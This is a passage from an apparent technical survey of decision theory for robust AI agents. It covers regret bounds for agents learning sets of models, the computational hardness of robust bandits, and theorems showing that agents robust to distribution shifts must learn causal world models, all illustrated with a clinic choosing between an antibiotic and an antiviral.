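| 10,000 | 4,000 | 960 | 0.81 |

Over 10,000 pulls, an expected utility maximiser should try the arm even with a credence of 0.8 that it is trapped, because the gain from a safe arm would be several times the expected loss. Of these two plans, the better one under minimax regret is to avoid the arm in runs shorter than about 2,400 pulls and to try it in longer ones. Under maximin expected utility, it is better to avoid the arm at any run length, because trying it always has the lower expected reward in a risky world.

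The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case rule did well in risky worlds partly because the agent's designers had included the right danger in its set of possible worlds. Suppose the set also contained a world in which the lower-paying arm was trapped. The lowest expected reward would then be −9.3 for the better-paying arm and −9.7 for the other. If the agent couldn't randomise, it would switch to the better-paying arm, which is trapped in every risky world of the experiment. If it could randomise, it would pull each arm half the time. A Bayesian agent that gave the extra world a credence of 0.001 would barely change its behaviour, because its threshold would move only from 0.04 to 0.041.

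### Regret bounds for learning a set

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies agents that have to learn which set of probabilities describes their environment. Each of the agent's models assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action. In each round the agent acts, and nature picks any distribution from the set that the true model assigns to that action. Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. One example is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can't give precise probabilities for what people will do, especially if they react to its earlier behaviour.

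They measure regret against the reward that the true model $M$ guarantees,

$$V_M=\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

so the regret over $T$ rounds is $T\,V_M$ minus the agent's expected total reward, for the worst behaviour of nature that the model allows. This is a more lenient benchmark than the one in the trap experiment. In the test with two ranges, $V_M$ is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret in this sense even if arm 1 is paying 0.7. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because earlier work had found a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

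Several models can be true at once, and low regret requires the agent to do about as well as the best guarantee that any true model offers. For example, if one model correctly guarantees that arm 1's average reward is always at least 0.6, the agent has to learn to get an average reward of about 0.6.

The same applies to the trap if "safe" and "risky" are separate models. To have low regret in a safe world, the agent must earn close to 0.7 per pull, so it has to try the higher-reward arm. In a risky world, it loses about 960 in total by trying that arm, which is negligible per round over a long enough run. The guarantee is therefore useful for losses an agent can recover from. If the first catastrophe ended all future rewards, no agent could have low regret in both worlds, because it would have to risk ending the game to discover that the arm was safe.

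Appel and Kosoy's bounds depend on a quantity that measures how much regret an agent must accept while it can't tell the remaining models apart. If this quantity shrinks as some power of the estimation error, and the agent can estimate well enough, then total regret grows more slowly than $T$. If it shrinks more slowly than any power, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^q$ for any $q<1$. The upper and lower bounds don't always match. For example, when the quantity shrinks as the square root of the error, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$, ignoring the cost of estimation.

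Their estimation method works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor that gains wealth if it is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The market sets its forecasts to keep total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when forecasts of reward are too high. It is needed because a forecast can fit a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if the model allows any average reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but never contradicts the model.

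For bandits with a linear structure, the resulting regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and linearly instead of quadratically with the dimension of the model class. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, the bound is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes. The previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. When regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, a hundred times as many rounds reduces the average regret per round by a factor of ten.

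These theorems weaken the grain-of-truth assumption but still require at least one model to allow everything that nature actually does. A very broad model is more likely to meet this condition, but it guarantees less reward, which lowers the benchmark the agent has to meet.

### What an agent can compute

Appel and Kosoy bound how many rounds an agent needs but not how much computation. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which an agent can choose each arm in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

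In this setting, the possible arms form a ball, such as an interval, a disc or a higher-dimensional ball, and so do the possible outcomes. The reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome, and nature can choose any distribution whose average satisfies them. For example, let the arm $x$ be a number between −1 and 1, let the outcome $(y_1,y_2)$ be a point in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be $y_1+y_2$. One hypothesis might be that $y_1$ averages $0.6x$, with no condition on $y_2$. At $x=1$, $y_1$ averages 0.6 and the disc limits the average of $y_2$ to at least −0.8, so the guaranteed reward is −0.2, the highest of any arm.

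The agent doesn't know the equations. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm learns them as follows:

1. Store a summary of the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far.
2. Score each arm by the lowest value, over all outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes that look unfamiliar given the summary. Choose the arm with the highest score.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and recalculate the average outcome after each pull.
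4. When the average has become unfamiliar enough, given the number of pulls behind it, add it to the summary and return to step 2.

The penalty raises the value of unfamiliar outcomes, so the algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within that hypothesis. This lets it explore, which the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment had no reason to do. The summary changes only about $\log T$ times, and regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is the known limit. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$ using their notes.

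The result requires the equations to stay a minimum distance from only just touching the edge of the outcome ball. Other small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard:

| Change to the setting | Can an agent learn efficiently? |
|---|---|
| None (arms and outcomes both form balls) | Yes |
| Arms form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle | Yes, by treating each corner as a separate arm |
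| Arms form a general shape with flat faces, such as a cube | No, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions |
| Outcomes form a simplex | No, with the same qualification |
| The arm can change the coefficients of the outcome in the equations | No, with the same qualification |

The simplex of outcomes is a particularly important case, because the probabilities of any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

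For the cube and the simplex of outcomes, the proofs use the maximum cut problem, which is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. For any network, Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis whose best arm gives such a division. They simulate a learner on that hypothesis and take the arm it chose in a random round. If the learner has low regret, this arm is probably close to the best one, so a learner that was also efficient would solve the maximum cut problem efficiently.

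In these cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm efficiently. Faster planning wouldn't always make learning efficient, because Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

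## A choice between two treatments: what an agent must know to handle every shift

The bandit agents could learn about an arm by pulling it, but sometimes an agent has to choose well straight after a change, before it sees any results. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment by making random decisions on the new ward. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent who makes nearly the best decision after every change of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

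### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a mechanism, which gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. For example, seeing smoke should raise your credence that there is a fire, but switching on a smoke machine doesn't start one (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

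Agents without such a model can fail when a mechanism changes. In another of Levine's examples, someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so the thermostat makes the room colder whenever it gets too cold.

The example of a clinic that has to order one treatment for all its patients shows why frequencies aren't enough. Each patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection. An antibiotic cures 90% of the bacterial infections, an antiviral cures 60% of the viral ones, and neither drug works on the other kind. The clinic's records also show whether each patient's well was contaminated.

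| | Bacterial | Viral |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated well | 16% | 4% |
| Clean well | 16% | 64% |

The two drugs cure the same number of patients when 40% of infections are bacterial. The base rate in the records is 32%, so the clinic should order the antiviral, which cures 41 patients in 100, compared with 29 for the antibiotic.

Then a flood contaminates every well. The right order now depends on why contaminated wells and bacterial infections went together.

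| Causal model | Bacterial share after the flood | Antibiotic cures, per 100 | Antiviral cures, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water causes bacterial infections | 80% | 72 | 12 |
| People with bacterial infections contaminate their wells | 32% | 29 | 41 |

Both models produce exactly the frequencies in the records, so a longer record from before the flood wouldn't help tell them apart. Richens and Everitt point out that any agent handling both covariate shift and label shift needs to know whether the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse. It usually can't learn this from their joint frequencies without further assumptions. Data from changed environments can help, even without diagnoses. If an outbreak of bacterial infections leads to more contaminated wells, the infections must be affecting the wells.

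The clinic with the diagnostic model relied on causal knowledge of this kind when it assumed that the disease still produced the same measurements.

Knowledge of mechanisms also lets an agent recompute a base rate that nobody has counted. If contaminated water causes the infections and a share $c$ of patients have contaminated wells, the bacterial share is

$$0.8c+0.2(1-c)=0.2+0.6c.$$

The clinic should order the antibiotic when $c$ is above one third. The model doesn't supply $c$, but the clinic can find it by testing wells instead of diagnosing patients, which may be quicker and cheaper.

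### How a switch of treatment reveals a probability

Levine explains the proof with a choice between an antibiotic and an antiviral, where the hidden variable is whether the infection is bacterial or viral. An observer sets the probability that it is bacterial, tells the agent, and watches for the point at which the agent changes treatment. Suppose the observer knows that the antiviral cures 60% of viral infections but doesn't know how effective the agent thinks the antibiotic is. If the agent switches to the antibiotic when the probability of a bacterial infection reaches 0.4, then $0.4a=0.6\times0.6$, so $a=0.9$ and the agent is acting as if the antibiotic cures 90% of bacterial infections.

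Richens and Everitt take the utilities as known and use the same trick to find the probabilities in the environment. Savage's theorem also derives credences from choices, but from choices between bets. Here the observer changes the environment itself, for example in a simulation:

1. Tell the agent that every well is clean. It chooses the antiviral, so it must expect a bacterial share below 0.4.
2. Make a fraction $f$ of the infections bacterial, whatever they would otherwise have been, and tell the agent. Increase $f$ until the agent switches to the antibiotic.
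3. At the switch, the total bacterial share must be 0.4. If $b$ is the share among the infections left alone, then $f+(1-f)b=0.4$. A switch at $f=0.25$ gives $b=0.2$.

The observer then repeats the procedure under other conditions.

| What the agent learns about the wells | First choice | Change that makes it switch | Bacterial share without that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | Antiviral | Make 25% of infections bacterial | 0.20 |
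| All contaminated | Antibiotic | Make 50% of infections viral | 0.80 |
| Left as they were | Antiviral | Make 11.8% of infections bacterial | 0.32 |

Intervening on the wells changes the bacterial share from 0.2 to 0.8, so the graph needs an arrow from wells to infections. The last row then gives the contamination rate, because $0.2+0.6c=0.32$ only if $c=0.2$. We can work out this rate from the agent's choices even though its utility doesn't depend directly on the wells and the agent may never see one. The general proof works backward in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

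### The theorem and its error bounds

In the theorem, the agent learns which change has occurred and answers with a policy, whose regret in the changed environment must stay within a limit. The permitted changes are local interventions, random mixtures of local interventions, and hiding some of the agent's observations. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by setting it to a constant or to its opposite.

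Richens and Everitt also assume that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. For almost all problems that meet these conditions, if an agent has zero regret after every permitted change, its decisions reveal the exact graph and probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. The exceptions involve exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much utility varies but never its average.

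In few real decisions do the agent's actions leave the environment unchanged, as the result requires. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result extends to agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools.

If the agent's regret can be as high as $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An agent that may lose up to 3 cures per 100 patients can switch at any bacterial share between 0.38 and 0.42. An observer who assumes that it switched at exactly 0.4 will estimate the share for clean wells at between 0.17 and 0.23, instead of 0.2. If the agent may lose up to 6 cures per 100, the range is 0.14 to 0.25. Errors of this size can also hide a weak causal link.

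Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two treatments and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They let the agent's regret be as high as 30% of the pre-shift difference in expected utility between the two decisions. The method still identified the direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

According to *Proof Explained for “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, the approximate proof also seems to assume that the agent doesn't randomise, that its regret is low for every observation and not just on average, and that its switching points are shifted versions of the ideal ones. The last assumption matters little with two treatments, because the observer can count how often the agent picks the antiviral as $f$ varies, and erratic choices near the ideal switch can't move that count outside the ranges above. Randomisation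 matters more, because the antiviral cures 30 more patients per 100 than the antibiotic when the wells are clean, so an agent that may lose 3 cures per 100 could pick the antibiotic one time in ten.

Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a low-regret policy after any intervention it knows about, and that its regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

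### Whether the agent has a model inside it

An agent could pass every test by looking up the best treatment for each change in a long list. The observer could still extract the causal model from the agent's answers, even though the agent did not use one to reach them. Levine notes that the theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls the paper's use of "world model" misleading for this reason. It adds that the recovered model uses the variables the observer chose, which may not match the agent's own concepts.

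The result is about information, which is what matters for a question about base rates. A list that gives the right answer after every flood, outbreak and change in the water supply contains the same information as the mechanisms, however the agent stores that information.

The observer also has to know the agent's utilities. If both drugs had the same cure rate, a good agent would switch at a bacterial share of 0.5, and a switch at $f=0.25$ would mean that $b$ was one third instead of 0.2. Many combinations of a model and a goal can lead to the same behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives unlimited exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each gave only a sampled choice.

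### How much depends on facing every shift

Mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables. An agent with low regret after every such mixture is therefore extremely capable, so it isn't surprising that it knows a lot.

An agent that faces fewer changes can know much less. If only the contamination rate changes, the agent needs to know that it should switch when one third of wells are contaminated, but not the two probabilities behind that threshold. Bacterial shares of 0.2 for clean wells and 0.8 for contaminated ones give this threshold, and so do shares of 0.1 and 1. An agent that believed one pair when the other was true would still make no mistakes. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of changes to reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. How much an agent has to know depends on which mechanisms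 might change, and someone has to judge that in advance.

### Many-step goals and average regret

Later theorems test an agent with varied goals instead of a changing environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that sees the whole state of an environment with fixed probabilities. For every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

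$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Before a series of attempts, the agent must commit to getting either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. If its choice switches when $k$ is about 30 in 100 attempts, it is acting as if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3.

For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error is at most 0.075. An agent with $\delta=0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has the same bound if it can pursue goals with 901 parts. An agent that is good only at goals for the next step need not have a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals gives no useful bound on the probabilities.

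Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret and allows the agent to randomise. The proof treats predictions as bets. Let the better side of a bet win with probability $\tfrac12+m$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. As a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, the agent's regret is

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the better side wins 80% of the time, then $m=0.3$, and a regret of 0.03 means that the agent picks the worse side 4% of the time. Low average regret therefore limits mistakes on clear bets but allows many when the two sides are almost equally likely. Even perfect choices in such bets show only which side is more likely. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by having the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with different known chances.

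Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the whole state. Suppose the same symptoms need the antibiotic after a flood and the antiviral otherwise. If the tests include enough cases of both kinds, an agent with low average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two situations. But if floods are very rare in the tests, an agent can ignore them and still have low average regret.

These results require the agent to know what its own actions do, which is less than it needs to handle every shift. Nayebi notes that such knowledge doesn't generally reveal how variables affect each other at the same moment. A clinic could know exactly what each drug does for its present patients and still not know what a flood would do. Knowing the effects of actions also doesn't settle counterfactual questions. If each of two drugs cures half the patients, they might cure the same half or opposite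 halves. An agent choosing one drug for a new patient doesn't need to know which, because each drug's expected utility is the same either way.

### When nobody announces the change

*An Illustrated Summary* objects that real agents don't receive a description of each change and have to detect it through their senses. In a comment on the post, one of the paper's authors agrees that providing a description is unnatural but points out that adapting without one is harder. An agent that could adapt using its senses alone could ignore any description and still meet the theorem's conditions, so it too must have learned a causal model.

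This is a good reply for agents that succeed, but often no agent can succeed. Suppose the bacterial share could be anything from 0 to 1 and the clinic receives no information about it. The clinic minimises its maximum regret by giving 60% of patients the antibiotic and the rest the antiviral, but that maximum is still 36 cures per 100 patients. No policy has low regret in every case, so the theorem implies nothing about what this clinic must know. The converse doesn't help either, because a perfect causal model yields the right order only if the clinic knows what has changed.

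Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, treat the change as one more thing to infer. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its environment. One of their examples is a delivery rover trained in a city with mild weather and then sent somewhere with different friction and visibility. The agent has a joint credence $b_\sigma(x)$ that the shift $\sigma$ has occurred and that the current state is $x$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new credence in each shift and new state $y$ is

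$$b_\sigma^{\text{new}}(y)\propto P(o\mid y)\sum_x P_\sigma(y\mid x,a)\,b_\sigma(x),$$

where $P_\sigma$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under the shift, and the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. For each possible shift, the agent predicts the next state using the mechanisms that would hold under that shift. It then gives more credence to the combinations that fit what it saw.

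Suppose that contaminated water causes bacterial infections and that the clinic's credence in a flood is 0.2. The expected bacterial share is $0.8\times0.32+0.2\times0.8=0.416$, just enough to favour the antibiotic. If one patient's laboratory test then shows a viral infection, the credence in a flood falls to 0.07 and the expected share to 0.35, so the clinic should order the antiviral. If the test shows a bacterial infection, the credence rises to 0.38 and the expected share to 0.50. The factory manager reasoned the same way about the raw material. The clinic can also use its causal model to predict what a flood would do, so it needs no records of earlier floods.

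Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for a fixed number of steps ahead, the value of the best plan is still the largest of a finite set of linear functions of the agent's credences. In the clinic's single decision, there is one function for each drug. Standard POMDP planning methods store these functions, so the methods still apply when the shift is unknown, although the number of functions can grow very quickly as the agent plans further ahead. The update keeps each $\sigma$ fixed over time, so it covers an unknown change that has already happened. An agent that expected further changes would need a larger model.

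Data can't always identify the shift. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, someone alters a fair coin so that it lands heads 75% of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of the original heads into tails. An agent betting on the altered coin doesn't need to know which. But if someone applied the same alteration to a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, the result would be 90% heads in the first case and 60% in the second.

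The agent also needs a prior over shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest a uniform prior when the agent has no prior knowledge, but this prior isn't neutral if the set contains every possible change to a mechanism. For the clinic, a uniform prior over all the ways of remapping the two infection types gives an expected bacterial share of 0.5, whatever the old records showed, and gives no credence to the possibility that nothing changed. The clinic would order the antibiotic before seeing any sign of a change. If it instead gave 0.8 credence to no change and spread the other 0.2 evenly over the shifts, it would expect a share of 0.356 and keep the antiviral. It would switch to the antibiotic only if its credence in a change were above 0.44.
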